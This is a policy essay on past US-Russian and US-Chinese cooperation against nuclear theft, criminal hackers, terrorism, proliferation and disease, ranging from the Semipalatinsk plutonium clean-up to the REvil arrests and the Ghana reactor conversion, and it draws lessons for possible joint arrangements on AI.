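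The three governments also kept the plutonium secret from the IAEA, although Kazakhstan had a legal duty to declare it. The United States and Russia, which had drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, were therefore helping a third state get around its inspection rules. Russia did not want the agency's international staff to learn about its weapons, and American officials feared leaks and delay. In official papers they called the plutonium "nuclear waste". Russian law forbade imports of such waste, so the label ruled out sending the plutonium secretly back to Russia, as the Americans had wanted. The agency's head of inspections heard about the project informally and thought the approach reasonable.

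Caution also caused other problems. When scavengers pried open one of the chambers, Russian scientists inspected it without any Americans present and reported that nothing was missing. American funding stopped in 2001, partly because the new Bush administration was reviewing the programme, and scavengers could tell from the half-built dome where to dig. In early 2002, Kazakh scientists reported that some of the boreholes had been breached. The Russians had surveyed the holes before work started, and a second survey showed that nobody had taken any plutonium.

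The work sped up after the presidents of the three countries agreed in 2010 to finish it within two years. Crews worked through the winter for the first time and finished in October 2012, after 17 years and $150 million. A few months later, a Kazakh team found five more places where plutonium lay near the surface. Harrell and Hoffman doubt that a formal treaty negotiation would have done better, but they think the scientists needed pressure from senior leaders much earlier.

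Avrorin's suspicion had some basis. American analysts could compare satellite images of the work with reports from the American manager on the ground, hoping to get better at interpreting signs of digging in Iran, China and North Korea. They were watching the clean-up, not stealing Russian secrets, but China might remember this if Washington ever proposed a similar project on AI.

### A partnership without duties

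By the mid-2000s Russia had recovered economically, and the two governments tried working together as equals. On 15 July 2006 Presidents Bush and Putin announced the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, with the United States and Russia as co-chairs. That October, 13 countries, including China, adopted its eight principles in Rabat. These cover guarding and accounting for nuclear material, catching smugglers, denying terrorists money and refuge, passing criminal laws, responding to attacks and sharing information.

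A country joined by writing to the co-chairs to endorse the principles, and both had to agree to admit it. The partnership grew to 90 members, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*. It mostly held workshops and exercises. In 2008 Kazakhstan and eight other countries rehearsed recapturing a nuclear facility near Almaty from terrorists. In 2012 Russia hosted an exercise on detecting smuggled material, and in 2015 the Netherlands held a mock trial to practise presenting nuclear evidence in court.

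The Global Initiative was a voluntary partnership, according to SaferGlobe (2016), a Finnish research group. Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, but a government could join the initiative and do nothing without breaking any law. That made the initiative easy to join and hard to assess, and a list of its exercises cannot show whether any of them helped a border guard catch a smuggler.

### Pledges at the summits

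President Obama wanted governments to make specific promises. He invited leaders to a Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010, and further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. The leaders agreed on a joint communiqué at each summit, but governments also announced what they would do themselves and reported on their progress at the next one. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint promises, known as gift baskets. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* counts 13 in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016.

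By 2016 governments had carried out more than three-quarters of the roughly 260 national pledges made at the first three summits, according to the White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016). The White House was describing its own president's project, and countries that write their own pledges can choose easy ones. But some results are easy to check. Fourteen countries and Taiwan removed all the highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium from their territory, which left none in South America. Ukraine sent away its last highly enriched uranium, enough for four bombs, in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea.

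The summits led to the removal or elimination of more than 1,500 kilograms of bomb material, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Security Summits*. That is less than a tenth of one percent of the world's stock of about 2,000 tonnes, most of which belongs to Russia and the United States. The pledges worked best with countries that had small amounts of material they did not need. Those countries may have been attractive targets for thieves, so the gain in safety was probably larger than the weight suggests.

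Russia stayed away from the 2016 summit, but a week earlier it had joined the United States and seven other countries in a statement about the Global Initiative's progress, written for the summit. China attended and was one of 38 countries that promised to apply stricter security practices at home.

### How it ended

The agreement behind the Nunn-Lugar programme expired in June 2013. Its replacement let American experts keep working with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, but not with the defence ministry. Then Russia seized Crimea and backed an insurgency in eastern Ukraine. On 16 December 2014, officials and scientists meeting in Moscow signed a declaration that ended most of the remaining cooperation, according to Bellona's account of the Boston Globe's reporting. American-funded security improvements ended at eight Rosatom sites, as did American funding for radiation detectors at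 Russian ports and border crossings.

The United States had also been pulling back. It had cut off cooperation on nuclear energy and science, and in the same month as the Moscow meeting Congress voted to withhold $92.3 million for security work in Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015) reports that Russia promised to pay for the planned work itself. The work may therefore have continued after cooperation ended, but the United States no longer had anyone at most of the sites to check.

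The two governments' cooperation lasted longest in other countries. In 2015 they were still bringing Russian-supplied uranium back from abroad, and that June the Global Initiative's members chose them as co-chairs for another four years. Putin sent the partnership a message of support in 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *President Putin Affirms Importance of GICNT* (2019). In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the partnership paused all official meetings "until further notice". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which kept a record of the partnership's activities until April 2026, lists none since.

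### Weakness or a shared threat?

Bunn told PRI (2015) that after the Ukraine crisis no Russian government could risk looking like "a weak country that needs US help". On this view, the cooperation depended on Russian poverty and American money, and Russia ended it once it could pay its own guards. The order of events fits this view quite well, since the Russian defence ministry left first and Rosatom said it would return only on a basis of "equality, mutual benefit, and respect".

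Lugar, by contrast, said the programme had shown that the threat of weapons of mass destruction could produce "extraordinary outcomes based on mutual interest", according to *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*. Semipalatinsk offers some support for this. Ilkaev had refused to go back until he saw photographs of the trenches, and when American money ran out in 2001, Russian officials pressed for work to resume. Russia was richer when it disclosed the most dangerous sites in 2005 than it had been in 1998, but it let the United States keep paying until the end.

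Neither Russia's poverty nor a shared threat fully explains the cooperation. Terrorists were as dangerous to Russia in January 2015 as they had been a month before, yet the work at Russian sites had stopped. The Global Initiative, which offered Russia equal status instead of money, continued for eight years after Russia annexed Crimea. I think Russia let Americans into its sites because it was poor, while a shared threat was enough to sustain joint work elsewhere until the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Even a war need not end such work, since American and Soviet officials kept meeting about proliferation after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

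### What an AI arrangement could borrow

China is not poor and would not accept American engineers in its laboratories in exchange for aid. The Global Initiative and the return of uranium from other countries are therefore better models for Washington and Beijing than Nunn-Lugar. The two governments could, for example, rehearse their response to an AI-assisted attack, or help other countries secure laboratories and computer networks.

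The spectrometer rule would also work for AI. Before the Americans took a reading, both sides agreed on the one fact they needed from it, and they destroyed the rest of the data. Two AI powers could similarly test whether each other's public models refuse dangerous requests and exchange only the overall result, so neither would have to reveal its list of questions about pathogens. Companies could also follow Russia's practice of disclosing a few sites first and waiting to see what the Americans did with them, by starting with one kind of warning about misuse. But this takes patience. Hecker had known the Russian scientists for six years before he asked them about Semipalatinsk, and the full disclosure took almost seven more.

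Countries could easily make similar pledges about AI, but those pledges would be harder to check. A country that has shipped out its last highly enriched uranium has none left for a terrorist to steal, whereas a company that deletes a model's weights cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. At Semipalatinsk, a second survey could show that the plutonium was still in the ground, because a thief would have had to take it away. A similar check on a model's weights could miss a theft, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

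## Why do governments shelter criminal hackers, and when do they stop?

American and Russian officials both had reason to fear a thief with plutonium, but a Russian official has much less reason to fear a hacker who robs only American companies. Some governments shelter hackers who attack only foreigners by declining to arrest or extradite them, and may also put them to work. Sheltering is a hard test for any plan for rivals to act jointly against non-state actors, because the government that could arrest the criminals often prefers to leave them alone.

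### What the state gains and what it pays

In May 2021 a ransomware gang later called Ransom Cartel advertised on a Russian-language forum for access to company networks anywhere outside the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics that includes Russia (The Hacker News, *Ransom Cartel Creator Gets 16 Years in Prison for Operating Ransomware-as-a-Service*, 2026). Such hackers felt fairly safe as long as they stayed in Russia and spared targets in the member countries, according to *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (2024), by the pseudonymous blogger Dissent.

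A government that shelters hackers whose victims are all abroad saves the cost of policing them, and their crimes bring foreign money into the country. It also keeps a pool of trained hackers. Researchers cited in The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) say criminal groups probably help the Kremlin deny responsibility for attacks connected with the war in Ukraine.

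Some of the most detailed public claims concern Evil Corp, a Russian gang that stole from bank accounts before it moved into ransomware. The US Treasury said in 2019 that the gang's leader, Maksim Yakubets, worked for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Britain's National Crime Agency added in 2024 that Russian intelligence had directed the gang to work against NATO countries, and that Yakubets's father-in-law, a former FSB officer, had protected the gang. These claims come from Russia's adversaries and rest partly on secret intelligence.

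American prosecutors have described similar links in court. In 2026 a judge sentenced Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian living in Moscow, to eight and a half years for his part in a gang linked to the ransomware group Conti. The gang stole data from more than 54 organisations. Many of its members were former Russian law enforcement officers, who used their contacts to search government databases and intimidate critics, according to Help Net Security's *Conti ransomware gang member sentenced to 102 months in prison* (2026). ITPro's *Ransomware negotiator sentenced for role in major cyber crime group* adds that the gang's leaders avoided taxes and military service. Friends in the police could grant such favours without any order from the Kremlin, so a president who wanted to end them would have to confront his own officials.

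China has also been accused of sheltering criminal hackers. In 2020 American prosecutors charged five Chinese hackers with breaking into more than 100 companies. According to the indictment, one of them boasted that his ties to the Ministry of State Security would protect him unless something very big happened.

The state mostly faces sanctions and worse relations, and it risks a crisis if a gang goes too far. The hackers risk arrest when they travel. Georgia arrested Zolotarjovs and sent him to the United States. Italian police caught Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who sold access to company networks, in Rome in January 2024, and he is now serving 81 months, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*.

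### The REvil arrests

REvil was a Russian-speaking gang that rented its ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, for a share of the ransoms. In 2021 it attacked the meat company JBS, which paid $11 million. Over the 4 July weekend it broke into software from Kaseya, a Florida company, and used it to attack more than 1,000 businesses worldwide, according to DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang* (2022). Earlier, in May, a related gang, DarkSide, attacked Colonial Pipeline, and petrol ran short on the American east coast.

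President Biden raised the attacks with President Putin in Geneva that June, and they set up an experts' group on ransomware. In the White House's *Background press call by a senior administration official on cybersecurity* (2022), the official said the Americans had used the group to pass on information about individuals in Russia who had attacked important infrastructure. By September the two countries had also revived a 1999 treaty on legal assistance that had been almost frozen for years. PIR Center's *Russia’s Cyber Diplomacy*, a Russian account, says that American evidence then enabled Russia to start acting against Evil Corp, TrickBot and REvil. Britain was still imposing sanctions on Evil Corp's members three years later.

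On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had arrested 14 people accused of working for REvil, at Washington's request. An American official said that one of those arrested was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine at the time, and many experts thought the arrests were meant to ease the tension, according to Krebs on Security's *At Request of U.S., Russia Rounds Up 14 REvil Ransomware Affiliates* (2022). The official said that Washington saw no connection with Ukraine, but would not comment on the Kremlin's motives. Moscow was also giving up very little, because the United States and its partners had broken into REvil's servers in October 2021 and the gang had already shut down.

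Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks later. Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, told the newspaper Kommersant that the White House had stopped taking part in the experts' group in March 2022, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The US National Security Council told CyberScoop only that the group had not met since the war began. CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a dead end, Russian media reports* also quotes a suggestion that the accused men's "unique experience" would help Russian special services against hackers from Ukraine.

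The prosecutions continued without American help. In October 2024 a St Petersburg court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years, though The Record reported the longest term as six and a half. In June 2025 four others received five years each but were released because the court counted their time in custody. They were convicted of trafficking in stolen payment card data, mostly from Americans, and the case did not cover the ransomware attacks.

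An American court sentenced Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian affiliate of REvil, to 13 years and seven months in prison. But the Russian cases were not just for show. The men released in 2025 had spent over three years in detention, even though Dissent had expected Russia to drop the charges once the United States lost interest. Eight of the 14 suspects faced charges in court, but nobody was charged there over the attacks on Kaseya or JBS.

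Moscow lifted its protection after an American president asked in person and supplied evidence, at a time when the gang was already finished and Russia wanted something from Washington. Contact about terrorism has been easier to revive. In November 2026 the FSB publicly thanked the United States for a warning about a possible attack on a Moscow park, which put Russian lives at stake, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia's FSB Thanks US Over Alleged Moscow Park Plot*. Khramov has said only that Russia would resume work on hackers if Washington reciprocated, according to TASS's *Russia ready to resume cooperation with US on cybersecurity*.

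### Two treaties

Police usually need foreign help with computer crime, because the attacker, the victim and the computers used for the attack are often in different countries. Most Western governments rely on the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States. Members agree to outlaw the same basic acts, such as breaking into a computer. If evidence is on a server in another member country, police can ask that country's 24-hour contact point to have the data preserved for at least 60 days. They then formally request the data. A member that refuses to extradite a suspect because he is its citizen must, if asked, refer the case to its own prosecutors.

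Russia and China have not joined the Budapest Convention. Russia objected especially to a clause that lets police obtain data stored in another member country without asking its government, if someone with the right to disclose the data agrees. It campaigned for a United Nations treaty instead. *Эстония подписала Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, calls Russia the treaty's initiator. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and 72 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. China, Russia, Britain and the European Union signed, but the United States did not sign there.

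The UN treaty covers illegal access, interference with computer systems, online child abuse and the laundering of criminal proceeds, according to VietnamPlus' *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*. Like the Budapest Convention, it has rules on extradition and evidence. But members must also help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the criminal never used a computer. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use this to pursue critics abroad. A member may refuse a request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, but it does not have to.

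More countries have signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime than have ratified it. A Russian prosecution official counted 95 signatories in October 2026, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). The treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. Only three countries ratified it in the first six months, the third being Vietnam in April 2026, according to SGGP's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Carl Thayer, an Australian scholar, thought the 40th ratification might come before signing closes on 31 December, according to VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* (2026). In September, Vietnam was urging other governments to hurry, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh* (2026).

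Russia and China already want to extend the UN Cybercrime Convention. According to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026), China's proposal for an additional protocol would make it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI. It could also make companies that provide technical support, advertising or payment services liable if they should have known that criminals were using them. Russia's longer list includes extremism, offences over "historical content" and the criminal use of AI. Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the EU want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone adds offences. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention already applies to crimes committed with AI if the act itself meets the definition of an offence.

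Both treaties mainly help police who already want to cooperate. A government can refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security, and if it must prosecute its own citizen, it still controls the prosecution. Russia could therefore ratify the UN treaty and go on sheltering hackers.

### The 2015 promise on trade secrets

In 2015 the United States and China made a narrower promise about their own conduct. American officials had accused the Chinese military of stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies. Prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in 2014, and Washington was preparing sanctions as Xi Jinping's 2015 state visit approached. On 25 September Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies an advantage. The promise did not cover espionage for national security.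 They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to hold regular ministerial talks on it.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that intrusions by 72 groups it believed to be working from China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The fall had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The indictments may have contributed, and so may Xi's reorganisation of the army and his campaign against corruption, which made it riskier for officers to hack for private profit. FireEye saw only some networks, and could have missed intruders who had become more careful.

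The improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two hackers, alleging that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies. By then the two governments were in a trade war, and Beijing had less reason to protect the relationship. At best, the promise reinforced a decline for two or three years, while Washington could credibly threaten sanctions and private companies could roughly measure the results.

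### Fraud centres

Online fraud harms people in both the United States and China. Criminal gangs hold trafficked people in compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos and force them to run romance and investment scams. According to *US, Britain to coordinate on scam center takedowns* (Greig, 2026), scammers stole more than $12 billion from Americans last year, which is probably a severe undercount. Chinese gangs run many of the compounds, but they also rob and imprison Chinese citizens, so Beijing has its own reasons to shut the compounds down.

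At first the United States and China pursued the same people separately. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born head of a Cambodian conglomerate, and seized about $15 billion in bitcoin. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency then accused the United States of hacking the bitcoin years earlier. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China.

In 2026 police from China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates closed nine fraud centres in the Dubai area and arrested 276 suspects in their first joint operation, according to Global Times' *Police of China, US and UAE conduct first joint operation* (2026). In July the FBI director, Kash Patel, and China's Minister of Public Security, Wang Xiaohong, met and agreed to work more closely. The two countries had just exchanged fugitives despite having no extradition treaty, according to The Straits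 Times' *China’s top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation*. Xi told President Trump in November that the work against fraud had produced results and could go further on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Global Times (2026).

Most of this account comes from Chinese officials and state media, and Washington has described the problem differently. When the US attorney Jeanine Pirro signed an agreement with Britain on scam centres in September, she said the goal was to "disable" the Chinese gangs behind them. Still, the arrests in Dubai were much easier than the REvil case, because the suspects were in a third state whose police were willing to act and neither power had to arrest anyone it found useful.

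### When the state is the thief

North Korea employs criminal hackers itself, so an extradition treaty would be useless against them. In 2016 its hackers stole $81 million by sending false payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. The FBI blames them for taking about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, estimates that they stole about $2 billion in total that year. UN experts reported in 2024 that they were investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks worth about $3 billion, and that the money reportedly helped to pay for weapons of mass destruction.

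But North Korea's hackers depend on China and Russia. American prosecutors said in 2018 that one of the men behind the Bangladesh theft had worked for a front company in the Chinese city of Dalian, and in 2020 they charged two Chinese men with laundering more than $100 million in stolen cryptocurrency. China and Russia both voted in 2017 for a UN resolution that required every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. A monitoring group of 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, reported in 2025 that North Korean computer specialists were still earning money from China and Russia.

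In March 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had been documenting North Korea's thefts. China abstained. It has long feared North Korea's collapse more than its crimes, and most of the victims are outside China. China could still do a great deal without publicly confronting its ally, such as closing the front companies and arresting the launderers, who are private criminals on its own soil.

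### What AI changes

AI agents can already do much of the work of a computer intrusion, so a small gang can attack more victims than before. Larger gangs use AI too. In November 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors and the FBI exposed a network that included former Conti members and used AI to automate phone calls, according to LB.ua's *В Україні викрили міжнародне хакерське угруповання яке отримало понад 40 млн доларів* (2026). Its members posed as IT support staff and persuaded employees to give up passwords or install remote-access software. At least 28 companies paid them more than $40.5 million in total.

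Sheltering hackers should become riskier for governments as small gangs grow more capable. The custom of sparing Russian targets depends on hackers who know the forums, live within reach of the FSB and value its tolerance. A newcomer who gets his skills from an AI model may have no such ties, and an AI agent that scans hundreds of networks can break into a Russian one by mistake. As more attacks hit the sheltering state's own banks and hospitals, its government should have more reason to arrest hackers in exchange for rivals doing the same.

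But being hit by hackers hasn't always changed a government's mind. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which the United States and Britain attribute to North Korea, spread to Chinese universities and petrol stations and to about 1,000 computers at Russia's interior ministry. Neither country made North Korea stop hacking. Ukrainian hackers have attacked Russia since 2022, and those attacks made Russia's own criminal hackers look more useful.

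A government that shelters hackers also has an easier option than ending that protection. Many ransomware programs already check a computer's language settings and stop running if they find Russian, and a gang could give an AI agent a similar instruction. The government could then punish the few gangs that hit local targets and leave the rest alone.

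## How have the United States and China worked together on terrorism, weapons and disease?

Before the recent joint arrests in Dubai, the two countries had worked together on and off since the 1990s against terrorists, arms smugglers, epidemics and drugs, with very uneven results. In 2017, for example, American and Chinese engineers were removing bomb-grade uranium from a reactor in Ghana while the United States was cutting the number of its disease experts in Beijing.

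### Who counts as a terrorist

On 12 September 2001 China's president, Jiang Zemin, promised President Bush that he would help fight terrorism. China had its own reasons to help, as bombs had gone off in the 1990s in Xinjiang, the home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, and some Uyghur militants had trained in Afghanistan. Within a year the FBI had an office in Beijing, which it had long wanted, and the two governments were holding regular talks on terrorism and its financing.

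Kan (2010), in *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation*, judges that the cooperation was limited. China sent no troops to the American-led coalition, and in 2007 a visiting FBI official was still asking for "more information". The main benefit was diplomatic, because the campaign against terrorism steadied relations that had soured after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001.

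Chinese support came with a dispute over the Uyghurs. In December 2001 the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, Francis Taylor, said in Beijing that Washington did not regard "East Turkestan" forces as terrorists. (East Turkestan is the Uyghur name for Xinjiang.) Eight months later the United States listed one such group, the East Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM), and joined China in asking the UN to sanction it. American officials said they had evidence that ETIM had links to Al Qaeda and had attacked civilians, and denied that the listing was a concession. But Kan notes that no group of that name had claimed any of the violence of the 1990s, and that Chinese officials had not mentioned it in public before September 2001. When Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage announced the listing, he also said Washington was grateful for China's support at the Security Council. The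 listing was probably connected to that support.

The United States held 22 Uyghurs at Guantánamo and reportedly let Chinese interrogators question them, but it refused to send them to China. By 2010 it had resettled 17 of them in Albania, Bermuda, Palau and Switzerland, and it had refused to list any other Uyghur group as a terrorist organization.

In October 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took ETIM off the Terrorist Exclusion List, which the United States uses to bar foreigners tied to terrorist groups. The State Department said it had seen "no credible evidence" of the group's existence for over ten years, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China's Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown*. By then China had detained more than a million people, mostly Uyghurs, in camps, and the department accused Beijing in its *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* of using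 counterterrorism as a pretext for genocide. Chinese officials accused Washington of a "two-faced approach", according to the American Security Project's *China, ETIM, and the Politics of Terrorist Designation Lists*.

The removal changed less than either side implied. Washington kept its financial sanctions on ETIM because the UN still lists the group. The State Department accepts that the Turkistan Islamic Party, which operates in Syria and Afghanistan, is a violent extremist group, but says Beijing is wrong to call it ETIM. Kan treats ETIM and the Turkistan Islamic Party as apparently the same organisation.

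The dispute has since moved to the UN Security Council. In November 2025 China was the only member to abstain when the Council lifted sanctions on Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former jihadist commander. China then delayed the removal of his old organisation from the sanctions list until February 2026. Maya Ungar of the International Crisis Group said the delay gave Beijing leverage over Syria's dealings with Uyghur militants close to its government (Massoud 2026, *UN Security Council removes Jabhat Al Nusra and HTS from sanctions list*).

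In June 2026 the United States, Britain and France also blocked a request from China and Pakistan to add the Balochistan Liberation Army to a UN terrorist list. The separatist group has claimed attacks near Karachi airport and at the Chinese-built port of Gwadar, and the United States lists it as a terrorist organisation, according to Hindustan Times' *US blocks China and Pakistan's bid to have UNSC designate BLA*. The UN list covers associates of Al Qaeda and Islamic State, so the United States had a legal argument for refusing, but China had earlier held up American-backed proposals to list militants based in Pakistan. In September, on the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks, a Chinese envoy complained to the Security Council of "selective counterterrorism measures and double standards", according to Xinhua's *China calls for solidarity, cooperation to fight terrorism* (2026).

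Beijing has already applied its definition of terrorism to AI. In August 2026 the same envoy, Sun Lei, said terrorist groups were using AI and urged governments to keep "violent terrorism, ethnic separatism and religious extremism" from exploiting new technology, according to Xinhua's *China calls for effective governance of emerging technologies to fight terrorism* (2026). Washington could not accept a rule requiring AI companies to refuse separatists, since it would cover peaceful Uyghur and Tibetan campaigners. The two governments would be more likely to agree on a rule about acts, such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's network, because they would not need to agree on whether the user was a terrorist.

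### China as a nuclear supplier

In the 1980s China sold nuclear materials to South Africa, India, Pakistan and Argentina without requiring IAEA safeguards, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's Changing Nuclear Posture*. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but in 1995 it reportedly sold Pakistan ring magnets, which centrifuges need. The Clinton administration decided not to impose sanctions.

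The United States could offer China nuclear trade in return for cooperation. The two countries had signed an agreement on civilian nuclear trade in 1985, but American companies could not use it until the president certified China's good behaviour. In 1997 China promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, and in January 1998 Clinton gave the certification, telling Congress that China had made "substantial strides". China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 with American support, weeks after signing a contract to build Pakistan a second power reactor. Some members of Congress objected to its joining because of its ties to Pakistan.

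Even so, China's conduct changed a great deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), an analysis for the US Congress, American government sources indicate that the Chinese state itself has stopped transferring nuclear and missile technology. Companies and individuals in China still sell relevant goods, particularly to Iran and North Korea.

The United States has responded by punishing the sellers. In September 2003 it imposed missile sanctions on NORINCO, a Chinese state-owned arms manufacturer, and in effect stopped satellite exports to China. It then waived six times another part of the penalty, a ban on certain Chinese imports (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Because the sanctions targeted companies and never the Chinese government, the two governments could keep talking, but Beijing could also treat each case as a matter for the company involved.

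### North Korea

From 2003 China hosted the six-party talks, in which the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas discussed ending North Korea's nuclear programme. The United States needed the help of a government with influence in Pyongyang, and China wanted to avoid a war on its border. In September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons. That month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. North Korea boycotted the talks for a year and tested a bomb in October 2006. The talks then resumed and led North Korea to disable part of its main reactor site, but they collapsed after December 2008.

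China's cooperation with the United States against North Korea's weapons programme went furthest in 2017. North Korea had tested long-range missiles and its largest nuclear bomb so far, President Trump was threatening war, and Washington had begun to penalise Chinese banks and companies that did business with Pyongyang. China voted for three new rounds of UN sanctions, which banned North Korean exports of coal, seafood and textiles and limited its oil imports. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost nine-tenths in 2018. Either power has rarely given up so much to join the other in putting pressure on its own ally.

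China's cooperation on North Korea sanctions didn't last. Trump met Kim Jong Un in June 2018, the danger of war receded, and Chinese leaders repaired their relations with Kim as the trade war with Washington grew. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American proposal for further sanctions, the first such veto since the Security Council began imposing sanctions over North Korea's nuclear tests in 2006. China seems to have pressured North Korea because it feared what Washington might do. Nobody threatens war over a third state's access to AI models, so Beijing would have less reason to pressure a client state over AI.

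### The reactors in Ghana and Nigeria

The clearest success involved about two kilograms of uranium. China had sold small research reactors to Ghana, Nigeria, Iran, Pakistan and Syria, where scientists use them to train students and analyse samples. The fuel was uranium enriched to about 90%. With enough of it, terrorists could try to build the simplest type of nuclear bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. Research reactors often stand on university campuses with little security.

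In 2009 American and Chinese officials agreed to replace the fuel in reactors that China had sold. According to Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, the United States would pay $1.7 million and build a test facility in China, and China would pay to convert the reactors.

The engineering was difficult because scientists needed the same flow of neutrons from a core of the same size, and less enriched fuel normally produces fewer. Teams from Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, and the China Institute of Atomic Energy designed a core with almost ten times as much uranium, enriched to only about 13%. They tested each new core in Beijing before shipping it. A prototype in China ran on the new fuel in 2016, followed by Ghana's reactor in July 2017 and Nigeria's in November 2018. In late August 2017 a plane took Ghana's old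 core back to Beijing.

Several things made this easier than most joint work. China had supplied the fuel and could take it back. Both governments could tell the job was done once the uranium was gone. Ghana kept a working reactor, so nobody had to pressure it. A civilian institute did China's share of the work, and no weapons secrets were at stake. Each side could also take credit at home. The US nuclear security agency described itself as "spearheading" the effort in the headline of its announcement (NNSA 2017), while China's ambassador called the project a new window in cooperation between China and Ghana, according to Xinhua's *Chinese institution completes converting Ghana's nuclear reactor into an LEU* (2017).

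An earlier project had none of these advantages. From 1994, scientists from the American and Chinese weapons laboratories visited one another to discuss guarding nuclear material and verifying a test ban. In 1999 a committee of Congress under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing warhead designs, partly through such visits. Four Stanford experts replied that no report contained any evidence that Chinese visitors had abused their access, but the exchange ended anyway. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017), Chinese officials wanted an apology before resuming it, and Washington would not give one. Nuclear security work restarted after September 2001 through other institutes. In 2016 China opened a training centre in Beijing, and much of its laboratory equipment came from the United States. By 2017 the Chinese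 weapons laboratory had still not taken part in the renewed work.

The work in Africa brought a small gain. Ghana's core held about one kilogram of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. American agencies had by then helped to return about 6,275 kilograms of nuclear material from 33 territories, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The engineers had started where the politics were easiest. Pakistani researchers watched the work in Ghana, but as of June 2020 nobody had converted the reactors in Pakistan, Iran or Syria.

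### Disease

In early 2003 Chinese officials hid the extent of SARS, a new respiratory disease that spread to more than two dozen countries and killed almost 800 people. The embarrassment led Beijing to rebuild its disease control system and accept more foreign help. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stationed experts in Beijing, advised a programme that trained Chinese outbreak investigators, and supported Chinese influenza laboratories.

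This cooperation helped ten years later, when a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in eastern China in March 2013. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on the day the government reported the first cases, and sent samples to the U.S. CDC within weeks. In 2014 both countries sent medical staff to fight Ebola in West Africa, and they later agreed to support a new disease control agency for the whole continent.

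By 2018 both countries were cutting back on the exchange. China had withheld newer H7N9 samples from American laboratories for more than a year. The United States was reducing its staff in China, and Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff there had fallen from about 47 to about 14 since Trump took office in 2017. The American adviser to the training programme for outbreak investigators was among those who left. Her job ended in July 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, and nobody can know whether she would have heard about it early. The dispute over the virus's origin then damaged the remaining cooperation. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for research in China that makes pathogens more dangerous, and in January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization.

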